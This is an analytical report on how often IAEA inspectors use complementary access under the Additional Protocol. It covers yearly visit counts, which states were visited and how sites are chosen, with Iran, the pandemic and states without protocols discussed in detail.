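# How often the IAEA uses complementary access, and what the visits have found

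## What complementary access is and where its use is recorded

Complementary access is a visit by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that a country has no hidden nuclear material or nuclear work. The IAEA verifies that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear programmes peaceful. Most of its visits are to plants and stores that a state has already reported, where inspectors compare the uranium and plutonium on hand with the state's records. Complementary access takes them to other places, such as another building on a nuclear site, a uranium mine, a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, or sometimes an address that the state has never mentioned. Inspectors normally give a day's notice. Only states that have accepted a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, receive these visits.

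### Why the IAEA needed wider access

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges each member state without nuclear weapons to accept "safeguards", the general word for the IAEA's checks, by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines such an agreement as covering all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, for the sole purpose of verifying that none of the material goes into weapons.

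But on a routine inspection, inspectors could go only to "strategic points", the places in a declared facility where they could take key measurements or rely on seals and cameras. *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), traces this limit to the negotiations of 1969–71, when some governments feared industrial espionage by inspectors. Governments also assumed that few states could afford a second, secret nuclear industry, and that any such industry would be easy to spot. On those assumptions, a state that cheated would have to take material from a declared plant, so inspectors watched those plants.

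Before 1991, inspectors checked the sites Iraq had declared under its safeguards agreement but missed its nuclear weapons programme. Much of the programme was well away from those sites, though DFAT recounts that some of the secret work took place at the declared sites, in buildings inspectors had no right to enter. Wider entry rights at declared sites would have dealt with the work hidden there but done little to expose the work elsewhere. Even with permission to go anywhere, inspectors would have needed information about where to go.

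In the IAEA Bulletin (1999), Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, described the weakness as one of completeness. Inspectors could test whether a state's declaration was correct, meaning that the listed material was present in the listed amounts, but they had tacitly assumed that the list was complete.

In 1993 the IAEA and its member states began a reform effort called Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and the two years they expected it to take. They found that existing agreements already permitted some of the measures they wanted, such as environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, water or vegetation so that laboratories can look for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors could take these samples wherever they already had access, but they needed new legal authority to go to new places. Governments did not want to reopen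 every safeguards agreement, so they negotiated an add-on. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member governments that oversees the agency, approved the model text in May 1997.

A state that brings an Additional Protocol into force must give the IAEA more information and wider access, called complementary access. Both are meant to remedy the failure to detect Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme. The state must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge components, its exports of specified equipment, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where that research involves no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years. Analysts can compare this information with satellite images, trade records and other states' declarations.

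Accepting an Additional Protocol is voluntary. By the end of June 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Of those 144, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six, India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, negotiated their own protocols. The protocols of China, Russia and India give inspectors no complementary access, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024). When the center compiled its list, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria were among the states with significant nuclear activities that had not begun to negotiate a protocol.

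### How it differs from an inspection

The IAEA uses "inspection" to mean a visit under the safeguards agreement, mainly to check declared nuclear material. Complementary access is legally separate from an inspection, even when the same people carry out both on the same day. Design information verification, in which inspectors confirm that a nuclear facility matches the description its owner government has supplied, is also separate. The table compares these visits. Its notice periods come from the standard safeguards agreement and the model Additional Protocol, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints.

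| Visit | Where inspectors go | Purpose | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Strategic points in declared facilities | Check material against the accounts | 24 hours for sealed stores and plants other than reactors, if they hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%; a week elsewhere; none for a random share |
| Ad hoc inspection | Places with material that the state has reported | Verify a state's first report, later changes to it, and material crossing its borders | 24 hours for cross-border transfers; a week otherwise |
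| Special inspection | Potentially anywhere in the state | Follow up when the state's information seems inadequate | As soon as possible after the IAEA and the state have consulted |
| Design information verification | Declared facilities, from construction to dismantling | Confirm that the facility is as the state described it | A week |
| Complementary access | Whole nuclear sites, other declared places, and places that the IAEA names | Three purposes in Article 4 of the model text | 24 hours; two hours or less on a site that inspectors are already visiting |

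The Additional Protocol mainly changed which places inspectors can visit, so although complementary access is often accurately described as a short-notice visit, the description is slightly misleading. Inspectors could already reach the most sensitive plants on 24 hours' notice and make some routine inspections with no warning. Only the two-hour rule made announced visits faster. It lets inspectors who are already on a site for an inspection or design information verification ask to see another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

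The IAEA already had a formal right to go almost anywhere through special inspections, but it hardly ever used it. When DFAT's paper appeared, more than eleven years after the Board approved the model text, the IAEA had sought a special inspection of a suspected undeclared activity only once, in North Korea in 1993. The Board had remarked in 1992 that such inspections should happen only on "rare occasions", and DFAT suggests that the longer the IAEA left the power unused, the more exceptional it came to seem. Asking for a special inspection had become close to making an accusation. Complementary access gave the IAEA an ordinary way into unfamiliar buildings, and by late 1999, when only eight protocols had fully entered into force, inspectors had already used it in two states.

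### The three purposes

Article 4 of the model text permits complementary access for three purposes, each with its own set of places.

The first purpose is to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities. To do this, inspectors may go to any place on a nuclear site, to uranium and thorium mines and mills, and to locations where the state has reported raw uranium, exempted material or certain wastes. They do not need to suspect wrongdoing. The IAEA chooses which of these places to visit and, under the text, may not verify the state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

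The second purpose is to resolve a question or inconsistency, meaning a gap or conflict between what the state has declared and what the IAEA has learned elsewhere. For example, an exporting country might report a shipment of reactor equipment that the importing country does not confirm. For this purpose, inspectors may visit factories and laboratories that work for the nuclear industry without holding nuclear material. They may also visit any other location the IAEA specifies, but there they must start with environmental samples and may go further only if the samples do not settle the matter. If a state cannot provide access to any of these places, it must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The IAEA must normally let the state explain itself before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In either case, it may not draw a conclusion until the state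 has had a chance to explain.

The third and narrowest purpose is to confirm that a state has decommissioned a closed facility, which in safeguards terms means that the facility can no longer handle nuclear material. Inspectors may visit the facility to check this.

The number of complementary access visits therefore doesn't show how often the IAEA suspected something. A visit to a storeroom on a well-run research site, in a state the IAEA has no doubts about, counts the same as a visit to a warehouse that an intelligence service has pointed out.

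### The broader conclusion and integrated safeguards

The IAEA also uses the visits in its yearly finding about each state. For a state without an Additional Protocol, it concludes at most that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), it must first evaluate everything it knows about the state's nuclear activities, carry out complementary access "as necessary", which sets no minimum number of visits, and address every anomaly and inconsistency. The broader conclusion means that the IAEA has seen no indication of hidden material, which is weaker than having shown that there is none.

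States benefit from the broader conclusion because it lets the IAEA move to integrated safeguards, a combined set of checks under both agreements with fewer inspections at declared facilities. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 70 states in 2018 and applied integrated safeguards in 67. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 75 states had the broader conclusion for 2025 and 63 were still being evaluated. A state can also lose the conclusion, and the IAEA was again unable to draw it for Ukraine, where conditions outside the government's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material.

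### The restricted report and the public statement

The IAEA's director general gives the Board a Safeguards Implementation Report each year. The cover of the report for 2018 is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". An appendix gives data on safeguards activities for each state. It sorts states into six groups by the agreements they have and, for those with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, by whether they also have the broader conclusion and integrated safeguards.

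The front of the document is public. Each year's Safeguards Statement is a page or two long and gives conclusions for whole classes of states. With the Board's permission, the IAEA also releases a background section, which in the report for 2018 has a box of worldwide totals, including 183 complementary accesses. The box also gives the calendar-days that inspectors spent in the field, the IAEA's usual measure of effort. That figure includes travel and rest days and combines inspections, design information verification and complementary access, so it cannot be used to work out how much of the effort went into complementary access.

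Some public summaries give only a combined total. The IAEA's news item on the statement for 2024 reported more than 3,000 "in-field verification activities". For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) relayed a similar figure from an IAEA video, nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states. In 2018 complementary access made up about 6% of the three kinds of visit combined. If the share is still similar, the number of complementary access visits could halve with little effect on the total.

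Several of the full reports have leaked, and those for 2015, 2018 and 2019 are online, so outsiders can compare countries in those three years. For most other years, the public has worldwide totals at best, plus whatever individual governments disclose.

Even the leaked tables list only activities. The IAEA never publishes its reason for a given visit, although inspectors must state it in their written notice to the government, along with what they plan to do. Under Article 10 of the model text, the IAEA reports its activities to the state within 60 days, and the results on any question or inconsistency within 30 days of establishing them. Article 15 requires the agency to protect commercial, industrial and other confidential information. The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, which predate the Additional Protocol, already barred it from publishing what it learned, apart from summary lists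 and whatever else the Board and the states concerned agreed to release. The model text does not bar a government from describing a visit to its own territory.

The main exceptions are disputes that reach the Board. In 2025 the IAEA's director general named three locations in Iran where complementary access had found man-made uranium particles. Iran had not declared nuclear material or nuclear-related activity at any of them. Few visits are publicized this way. If inspectors ask about a building, look inside and are satisfied, the only public record is one more visit in the total. The same is probably true when a visit leads a government to correct its declaration without a dispute, so outsiders are likely to undercount the smaller findings from complementary access.

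## How many visits take place each year

IAEA inspectors made 149 complementary access visits in 2019, the latest year with a count in the series below, compared with 183 in 2018 and 64 in 2015. Worldwide, that ranges from about one visit a week to one every two days.

### The annual series

Most of the numbers for the early 2000s come from the IAEA's yearly reports to its General Conference, the annual meeting of all its member states. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2003) reports 81 visits in roughly the year to mid-2003, and the 2006 edition reports 105 in the year to mid-2006. The 2005 edition gives the number of states visited but not the number of visits. *The Safeguards Statement for 2003*, also from the IAEA, gives a count for that calendar year.

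The later counts come from three leaked IAEA reports. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016) gives the figures for 2014 and 2015, the report for 2018 gives those for 2017 and 2018, and *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) gives the figure for 2019. The counts for 2017 to 2019 do not depend on the leaks, because World Nuclear News published the same numbers in *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* and *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*.

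For several years with no count of visits, the table still gives the number of states with a protocol. These numbers come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007), its news item on 2020, its *In-field Nuclear Verification Effort Continues to Grow*, which covers 2021, and a newsletter by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA).

| Period | Visits | States visited | States with a protocol | Visits per state with a protocol | Source |
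|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | missing | missing | missing | – | – |
| 2002 | missing | missing | 27 | – | IAEA, statement for 2003 |
| Mid-2002 to mid-2003 | 81 | 15 | 35 | 2.3 | IAEA, 2003 conference report |
| 2003 | 101 | 21 | 40 | 2.5 | IAEA, statement for 2003 |
| 2004 and 2005, calendar years | missing | missing | missing | – | – |
| Mid-2004 to mid-2005 | missing | 37 | 67 | – | IAEA, 2005 conference report |
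| Mid-2005 to mid-2006 | 105 | 37 | 72 | 1.5 | IAEA, 2006 conference report |
| 2006 | missing | missing | 75 | – | IAEA, statement for 2006 |
| 2007–2013 | missing | missing | missing | – | – |
| 2014 | 78 | missing | 118 | 0.7 | IAEA, report for 2015 |
| 2015 | 64 | missing | 121 | 0.5 | IAEA, report for 2015 |
| 2016 | missing | missing | missing | – | – |
| 2017 | 140 | 42 | 127 | 1.1 | IAEA, report for 2018 |
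| 2018 | 183 | 51 | 129 | 1.4 | IAEA, report for 2018 |
| 2019 | 149 | 35 | 131 | 1.1 | IAEA, report for 2019 |
| 2020 | missing | missing | 131 | – | IAEA, news item |
| 2021 | missing | missing | 132 | – | IAEA, news item |
| 2022 | missing | missing | missing | – | – |
| 2023 | missing | missing | 136 | – | JAEA |
| 2024 | missing | missing | 137 | – | JAEA |
| 2025 | missing | missing | 138 | – | European Union, 2026 statement |

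"Missing" means that the series has no figure for that year, not that no visits took place. The IAEA probably compiled a count every year, but it gave only the combined total for all kinds of visit in its news items on 2020, 2021 and 2024.

The row for the period to mid-2003 overlaps the row for calendar 2003, so adding their counts would count some visits twice. The visit counts include some visits in Taiwan, where the IAEA applies the same measures, and one in 2019 at a European Commission site, but the state counts exclude Taiwan and the Commission. The protocol figures for mid-2003 and mid-2005 cover every state with a protocol in force, while the others cover only states that also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This changes the totals by only a handful of states and barely affects the rates.

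### Visits per state

Between 2003 and 2019 the number of states with a protocol more than tripled, from 40 to 131, while the number of annual visits rose by only about half, so visits per state fell from 2.5 to 1.1. The decline was uneven, with a low of 0.5 in 2015 and a partial recovery to 1.4 in 2018.

Some of this fall reflects the kind of state that joined. Haiti, Palau and the Marshall Islands, which all brought protocols into force in 2005 or 2006, have little for inspectors to look at. It makes more sense to count only states with what the IAEA calls significant nuclear activities. A state qualifies if it has any nuclear material in a facility. Of the states with protocols, 25 qualified at the end of 2003 and 47 in mid-2006. Visits per qualifying state fell from 4.0 in 2003 to 2.2 in the year to mid-2006, so the arrival of very small states cannot explain all of the fall.

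In those years the IAEA seems to have spread a fairly fixed number of visits over more countries. It visited 21 states in 2003 and 37 in the year to mid-2006, but made only four more visits in the later period. The number of declarations states sent in under their protocols grew much faster, from 365 in 2004 to 1,540 in 2005, according to the IAEA. The agency was also short of laboratory capacity and staff, and in 2005 results from environmental samples took eight months on average, against a target of three. That backlog could well have discouraged extra visits, though the IAEA did not make that connection.

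In 2019 inspectors used complementary access in 35 states, roughly a quarter of those that had accepted a protocol.

### The share of all fieldwork

In 2018, the peak year in the series, inspectors carried out 2,195 inspections, 633 design information verifications and 183 complementary accesses. Complementary access made up about 6% of these 3,011 visits and about 2.4% of the time inspectors spent in the field (329.5 of 13,611.5 calendar-days). The IAEA had 276 inspectors at the end of that year, so there was less than one complementary access per inspector.

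The next table gives the same calculation for the other years with enough data, using figures from the IAEA reports for 2015, 2018 and 2019.

| Year | Inspections | Design information verifications | Complementary accesses | Complementary access as a share of visits | Complementary access as a share of calendar-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,114 | 618 | 78 | 2.8% | missing |
| 2015 | 2,118 | 623 | 64 | 2.3% | missing |
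| 2017 | 2,102 | 601 | 140 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 2018 | 2,195 | 633 | 183 | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| 2019 | 2,179 | 625 | 149 | 5.0% | 2.1% |

The IAEA reported 2,363 inspections for 2003 but did not report the number of design information verifications, so a comparison with later years has to use inspections alone and is rougher. Inspectors carried out one complementary access for every 23 inspections in 2003, one for every 33 in 2015 and one for every 12 in 2018.

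The share of calendar-days probably understates the effort that complementary access takes. In 2018 a complementary access took 1.8 calendar-days on average, while an inspection or design information verification took 4.7. Inspectors often make a complementary access during a trip they are taking anyway, and the travel days are then presumably counted under the inspection. The state-by-state tables in the IAEA report support this reading. Six states, among them Croatia, Cuba and Viet Nam, received a single complementary access in 2018 and no other visit, so inspectors had to travel there specifically for it. Those six visits took 46 calendar-days, nearly eight each, while the other 177 averaged 1.6.

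### Why the number goes up and down

In its report for 2018, the IAEA wrote that the number of complementary accesses in states with protocols had "fluctuated according to the Agency's verification needs" over the years. It used the same sentence in its report for 2019. This explanation fits the 31% rise in visits in 2018 and the 19% fall in 2019 equally well, and nobody outside the agency can check it without an independent measure of what the agency needed to verify.

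The steadiness of the IAEA's other verification work indirectly supports this. Across the five years in the table above, the number of inspections stayed within about 5% and the number of design information verifications within about 6%, while complementary access varied almost threefold. Inspections follow the amount and movement of declared material, which change slowly. The IAEA can adjust complementary access more easily than any other part of the work, and it evidently does.

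Growth in the number of states with protocols and in the number of declarations does not explain the changes in the number of visits. From 2014 to 2018 visits more than doubled, while the number of states with protocols grew by 9% and the number of declarations that the IAEA evaluated grew by 22%. In 2019 the agency received about 7% more declarations than in 2018 but made fewer visits. Staffing does not explain the jump in 2018 either. The IAEA had 224 inspector-years available for fieldwork in 2017 and 223 in 2018, and total calendar-days in the field fell slightly.

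Complementary access visits nearly tripled between 2015 and 2018, while the number of states where the IAEA applied integrated safeguards rose from 54 to 67. Integrated safeguards may have saved effort at declared facilities, but they did not hold down complementary access over those years, so they seem an unlikely reason for the low numbers of 2014 and 2015.

The number of formal replies the IAEA sent states on questions or inconsistencies it had raised with them rose and fell with the number of visits. It sent 17 in 2017, 24 in 2018 and 18 in 2019. More open questions may have led to more visits, as the agency's explanation implies, or more visits may have settled more questions. Three years of data are too few to tell which.

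The fall in 2019 also seems to be partly due to rotation in which countries the IAEA visits. Visits to states under integrated safeguards fell from 115 to 94, which accounts for 21 of the worldwide drop of 34. Eleven of these states received a total of 14 visits in 2018 and none in 2019, while only two had none in 2018 and at least one in 2019. The IAEA visits many of these states in some years and not in others, so a drop of this size need not mean that it had become less interested in making visits.

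#### Iran

The most specific explanation offered for the rise in visits is that Iran began applying its protocol provisionally in January 2016, under its nuclear deal with six world powers. The timing fits, since the IAEA made 64 visits worldwide in 2015 and 140 in 2017.

But Iran accounts for less than half of the increase. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, Iran received 33 of the 149 visits that year. Other places received the remaining 116, up from 64 in 2015, when Iran was not applying the protocol and received none. Iran therefore accounts for 33 of the 85 additional visits between those two years. It would account for the whole rise to 2017 only if it had received 76 visits that year, more than double its 2019 figure. Something else pushed the number up at about the same time, and the only reason the IAEA gave in its reports for 2018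 and 2019 was its remark about verification needs.

An earlier episode gives weaker evidence about Iran's effect on the worldwide count. Iran agreed in late 2003 to act as if a protocol were in force, and withdrew that cooperation in the year to mid-2006. There were 101 visits worldwide in 2003, nearly all before Iran agreed to cooperate, and 105 in the year when it withdrew. These counts show no effect from Iran, but the count for 2004, when an effect would be most likely to appear, is missing.

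Iran stopped applying the protocol again on 23 February 2021. If nothing else had changed from 2019, that would have cut the worldwide number to about 116 a year, or 0.9 for each state with a protocol. The combined totals are too imprecise to confirm this, because a drop of 33 visits is about 1% of all the IAEA's visits in a year and the agency rounds its recent totals to "more than 3,000". The combined total rose in 2021 because other work more than made up for whatever stopped in Iran.

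#### The pandemic

The pandemic came after the last count in the series, so it explains none of the changes above. It is less clear whether it caused a dip in 2020. The IAEA (2020) told its members that it had done all its most time-critical fieldwork and rescheduled activities that could wait. It chartered aircraft for the first time to transport its inspectors. In its summary for the year, the IAEA reported 2,856 visits of all kinds and 12,767 days in the field, plus a separate 2,362 days for quarantine. Visits and field days were each only about 3% lower than in 2019.

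Complementary access could have fallen sharply even with that small drop overall. If the visits kept their 5% share, there were about 144 of them in 2020. If they accounted for the whole drop of 97 visits, there were 52. A figure nearer 144 seems more likely, because inspectors who had already served their quarantine could ask to see another building on the same site with little extra effort. Visits that needed their own trip would have been the obvious ones to postpone, since the IAEA has timeliness targets for checking declared material and only has to carry out complementary access "as necessary".

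In 2021 the IAEA carried out activities left over from 2020 and spent more than 14,500 days in the field, about 14% more than the year before. The combined number of visits rose by much less, from 2,856 to somewhat over 3,000. Some states still had travel restrictions, and inspectors may have completed less work per day in the field than before the pandemic.

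## Which states are visited and how they are chosen

Inspectors made 183 complementary access visits in 2018, in 51 states and Taiwan. Iran received 41 visits, Japan 24, and Canada and Ukraine ten each. Another 25 states received one visit each, and 14 received two. These figures come from the state-by-state appendix to the IAEA report for that year. The reports for 2015 and 2019 have similar appendices, and the table below uses all three to show visits to Taiwan and the eight states with the most visits in 2018.

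| Place | Visits, 2015 | Visits, 2018 | Visits, 2019 | Nuclear facilities, 2018 | Visits per facility, 2018 | Inspections, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 0 | 41 | 33 | 21 | 1.95 | 385 |
| Japan | 16 | 24 | 24 | 125 | 0.19 | 311 |
| Canada | 6 | 10 | 12 | 34 | 0.29 | 240 |
| Ukraine | 3 | 10 | 7 | 38 | 0.26 | 57 |
| South Korea | 5 | 9 | 7 | 46 | 0.20 | 69 |
| Germany | 7 | 7 | 5 | 67 | 0.10 | 182 |
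| Kazakhstan | 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 0.54 | 10 |
| South Africa | 3 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 0.33 | 51 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 0.27 | 12 |
| Everywhere else | 20 | 65 | 45 | – | – | – |
| Total | 64 | 183 | 149 | – | – | – |

### A few states receive about half the visits

In each of the three years, four states accounted for about half of all visits. The four states changed over the period, partly because Iran was not applying its protocol in 2015.

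| | 2015 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that received a visit | 20 | 51 | 35 |
| States that received exactly one | 7 | 25 | 13 |
| Share of visits in the top state | 25% (Japan) | 22% (Iran) | 22% (Iran) |
| Share in the top four states | 53% | 46% | 51% |
| The same, leaving Iran out of the count | 53% | 37% | 43% |
| Share in places with the broader conclusion | 95% | 66% | 70% |

Outside Iran, visits became much less concentrated as their number grew, because much of the increase came from inspectors going to more countries. Iran accounts for 41 of the 119 additional visits between 2015 and 2018. Another 47 took place in 33 other states that had received none in 2015, usually one or two in each. Romania and Uzbekistan, for example, went from none to three each, and Italy, Poland and Spain from none to two. The remaining 31 are the net increase in places that inspectors had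 already visited in 2015.

Fifteen states received visits in all three years. Most are countries with large nuclear industries, but the group also includes Chile, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 131 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol at the end of 2019, 76 received no visit in any of those years. Most of these have little or nothing nuclear to inspect, but a dozen have nuclear facilities, including Slovakia with seven and Armenia with three. Inspectors may have used complementary access there in other years.

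### Visits and the size of the nuclear industry

Japan had six times as many nuclear facilities as Iran in 2018 but received little more than half as many visits. Iran received about two visits per facility, while Japan received about one for every five facilities. Most other countries with large nuclear industries had rates closer to Japan's. South Africa, Canada, Ukraine and South Korea received one visit for every three to five facilities, and Germany received one for every ten.

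Facilities are an imperfect measure, because complementary access also covers mines, factories and other places that the IAEA does not count as facilities. Eleven of the states that received visits in 2018 had no nuclear facility. Kyrgyzstan received two visits, and Malawi and Mongolia one each. Inspectors may have visited uranium mines or old processing sites in some of these countries, but the IAEA did not publish the locations.

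Iran's 22% share of complementary access in 2018 was only slightly higher than its share of other inspection work. Inspectors were in Iran constantly that year because of its uranium enrichment and its nuclear deal, and it received 18% of inspections and 19% of design information verifications worldwide. Iran received about 11 complementary accesses for every 100 inspections, compared with 18 in Ukraine, 13 in South Korea, 12 in South Africa, 8 in Japan and 4 in Germany.

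This second comparison is not entirely fair to the other countries, because integrated safeguards had already reduced their inspections, which raises their ratios. It also can't show whether the IAEA was right to inspect Iran so heavily. But it does suggest that the IAEA largely uses complementary access where its inspectors are already working, which the two-hour rule makes likely.

### Most visits go to states with a clean finding

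Of the 183 visits in 2018, 121 took place where the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion. Inspectors made 119 of these in states under integrated safeguards and in Taiwan, and one each in Jordan and Turkey. Another 60 took place in states that the IAEA was still evaluating, 41 of them in Iran. The other two were in France, which has nuclear weapons.

The imbalance was even greater in 2015, when only three of the 64 visits went to states under evaluation, one to Mexico and two to the United Arab Emirates. The IAEA has not yet satisfied itself about hidden activities in states under evaluation, but most of them have tiny nuclear programmes or none. Even leaving out Iran, these states received more visits per facility in 2018 than places with the broader conclusion. The 58 states other than Iran had 20 nuclear facilities and received 19 visits, about one per facility, although nine of those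 visits were to states without any. Places with the broader conclusion had 567 facilities and received about one visit for every five.

Because the broader conclusion is a yearly finding, the IAEA still needs evidence about states that have already received it. A visit to Canada or Japan, for example, helps support the next year's conclusion. But 34 of the 70 states with the conclusion for 2018 received no complementary access that year.

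Libya is an extreme case. It had two nuclear facilities under safeguards in 2018, but the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for it without carrying out any inspections, design information verifications or complementary accesses there during the year. The IAEA made no visits in 2019 either, and that year it moved Libya back to the group of states without the conclusion.

France's two visits served a different purpose. A nuclear-weapon state may legally keep material outside safeguards, so a visit there cannot show that all its material is in peaceful use. The IAEA says it uses protocols in these states partly to obtain and check information that could strengthen its conclusions about states without nuclear weapons. For example, a French exporter's trade records might help to test another country's declaration. The United Kingdom and the United States received no complementary access in 2018,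 and none of the five nuclear-weapon states received any in 2019.

### How the IAEA chooses places

The model protocol rules out mechanistic or systematic checks, so inspectors cannot work through every building on a state's list. For the ordinary purpose of assuring the absence of hidden activities, they get access "on a selective basis", and the agency chooses where to go.

For most states, the choice starts with what the IAEA calls acquisition path analysis, which examines how the state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. Analysts consider whether the state could divert material from a declared plant, misuse a declared plant to make material it does not report, build a secret plant, or import material secretly. They then work out which steps each route would require, given the state's existing industry and skills, and roughly how long it would take.

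To obtain plutonium, a state with a research reactor but no plant for extracting it from spent fuel would have to remove fuel from the reactor and process it elsewhere. Inspectors already cover the first step by regularly checking the fuel. Complementary access could help with the second by letting them look at other laboratories on the site, especially those with shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. In a state that makes centrifuge parts but has no declared enrichment plant, visiting the workshop would be more useful.

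Based on this analysis, the IAEA sets technical objectives for particular places or groups of places. It puts these into a "State-level approach", along with the checks that would meet them, and an annual implementation plan sets out the work for each year. The IAEA consults the state while developing the approach, particularly about the checks inspectors will carry out there. The state therefore knows the general plan, but it need not learn which building inspectors want to see until they give notice.

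By the end of 2018 the IAEA had developed State-level approaches for 130 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. These included all 67 states under integrated safeguards but only 35 of the 59 states with protocols that were still under evaluation. The IAEA's list includes none for Iran, the most-visited state. The agency plans field activities in states without a State-level approach using older standard criteria, so these approaches explain most choices elsewhere but not the 41 visits to Iran.

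Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA also replaces some scheduled inspections with short-notice inspections on randomly chosen dates. An inspector who arrives for one can then request complementary access elsewhere on the site, so the timing of that access is hard to predict too. Because of this randomness, a limited number of visits can put many buildings at some risk of inspection.

The figures are consistent with the IAEA choosing facilities partly by analysis and partly at random. If it drew facilities only at random worldwide, each country would receive visits roughly in proportion to its number of facilities. Iran's visits were clearly not in proportion, and the gap between Kazakhstan and Germany is also wide. But the rotation of visits among smaller states would fit random draws.

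#### What limits the choice

The IAEA can only choose among places it knows about, and many declarations are late or missing. In 2018, 24 states with protocols in force sent no declarations under them, and 17 of those had never sent their first. In each of the five years to 2018, the IAEA found problems with the declarations of more than 30% of states with protocols. Many of these states have little to declare. Missing declarations do not rule out a visit, since Malawi sent none in 2018 and still received one.

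Governments can also make visits difficult. About a tenth of states caused problems with inspectors' visas in 2018, and about a fifth restricted which inspectors the IAEA could send. The IAEA complained that several states had delayed access, refused environmental sampling or kept inspectors out of places they needed to see. Some of these limits applied to locations where inspectors wanted to confirm there were no undeclared material or activities, which is the main purpose of complementary access. The agency did not name the states or count the refusals. Planned visits also need United Nations security clearance, which can rule out travel to dangerous areas.

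### Complaints of discrimination

State-level planning has been controversial because it deliberately treats states differently. Under the older criteria, two reactors of the same type got much the same checks wherever they were. From 2012, Russia and several other governments objected that the newer method could let the IAEA single out countries for political reasons. They worried about subjective judgements of a state's intentions and about information from foreign intelligence services.

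The IAEA replied in two papers to its Board, in 2013 and 2014. It argued that it would apply the same process to every state, and that differences between state plans would rest on objective, technical factors, such as a state's nuclear industry and type of safeguards agreement. It also said the method gave inspectors no new legal rights.

The agency has since tried to make its decisions more uniform. In 2018 it reported changes to its procedures and training intended to ensure "consistency and non-discrimination". In 2019 it expanded peer review of its annual plans, so that staff who had not written a plan would check it. That year it also added an assurance to its yearly report that it followed "uniform internal processes and defined procedures".

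Outsiders can do little to test that assurance, because the IAEA does not publish the annual plans or the reasons for individual visits. Iran's rate per facility could support a complaint of unequal treatment, but its rate per inspection is evidence against it. Neither figure is conclusive, since the IAEA could have had good technical reasons for visiting Iran more often, and a fair procedure would still produce unequal numbers. A critic would need to find two states with similar industries, agreements and unanswered questions that were treated differently.

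The law creates a larger inequality, because a state that refuses an additional protocol is not subject to these visits, however large its nuclear industry.

### States that inspectors cannot visit this way

At the end of 2018, 45 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements but no additional protocol in force. Inspectors carried out 135 inspections and 78 design information verifications in these states that year, but no complementary accesses. Most of the 45 have minimal nuclear activities. The eight states listed below had all 79 of the group's nuclear facilities.

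| State | Nuclear facilities, 2018 | Inspections, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 34 | 51 |
| Brazil | 23 | 52 |
| Egypt | 9 | 9 |
| Algeria | 5 | 7 |
| Belarus | 5 | 13 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 2 |
| Syria | 1 | 0 |
| Venezuela | 1 | 1 |

The 45 states had only about 2% of the nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, but they had eight of the 19 uranium enrichment plants under safeguards worldwide. Enrichment is one of the two main routes to weapons material, so the gap is larger than their share of material makes it look. Inspectors visit these plants, and in Argentina and Brazil a joint agency of the two countries also takes part in safeguards. Without a protocol, however, the IAEA cannot use complementary access to look for an undeclared plant elsewhere in the country. It can still request a special inspection, a right it has rarely used.

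Some of the 45 had signed protocols but not brought them into force, including Belarus and Malaysia, which signed in 2005. Syria had not signed one, although the IAEA considered it very likely that a building destroyed there had been an undeclared reactor.

The IAEA also cannot use complementary access in the states outside the NPT that are known or widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Israel and Pakistan have no protocol, and their safeguards agreements cover only specified facilities and items. India's protocol does not provide for the visits. In 2018, the IAEA was not carrying out any safeguards in North Korea. Another 11 states, all NPT members, had not yet brought into force the safeguards agreement that the treaty requires.

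The number of states without a protocol has fallen somewhat since then, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria were still among them in 2024. Visits to Iran, which had received more than a fifth of the total in both 2018 and 2019, ended when it stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

#### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia had no nuclear facilities under safeguards in 2018 and received no visits of any kind. It had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures for states with very little nuclear material. Its protocol was the original version, which also suspends the IAEA's right to make ad hoc and special inspections. Saudi Arabia gave up that exemption at the end of 2024, as it prepared for a larger nuclear programme.

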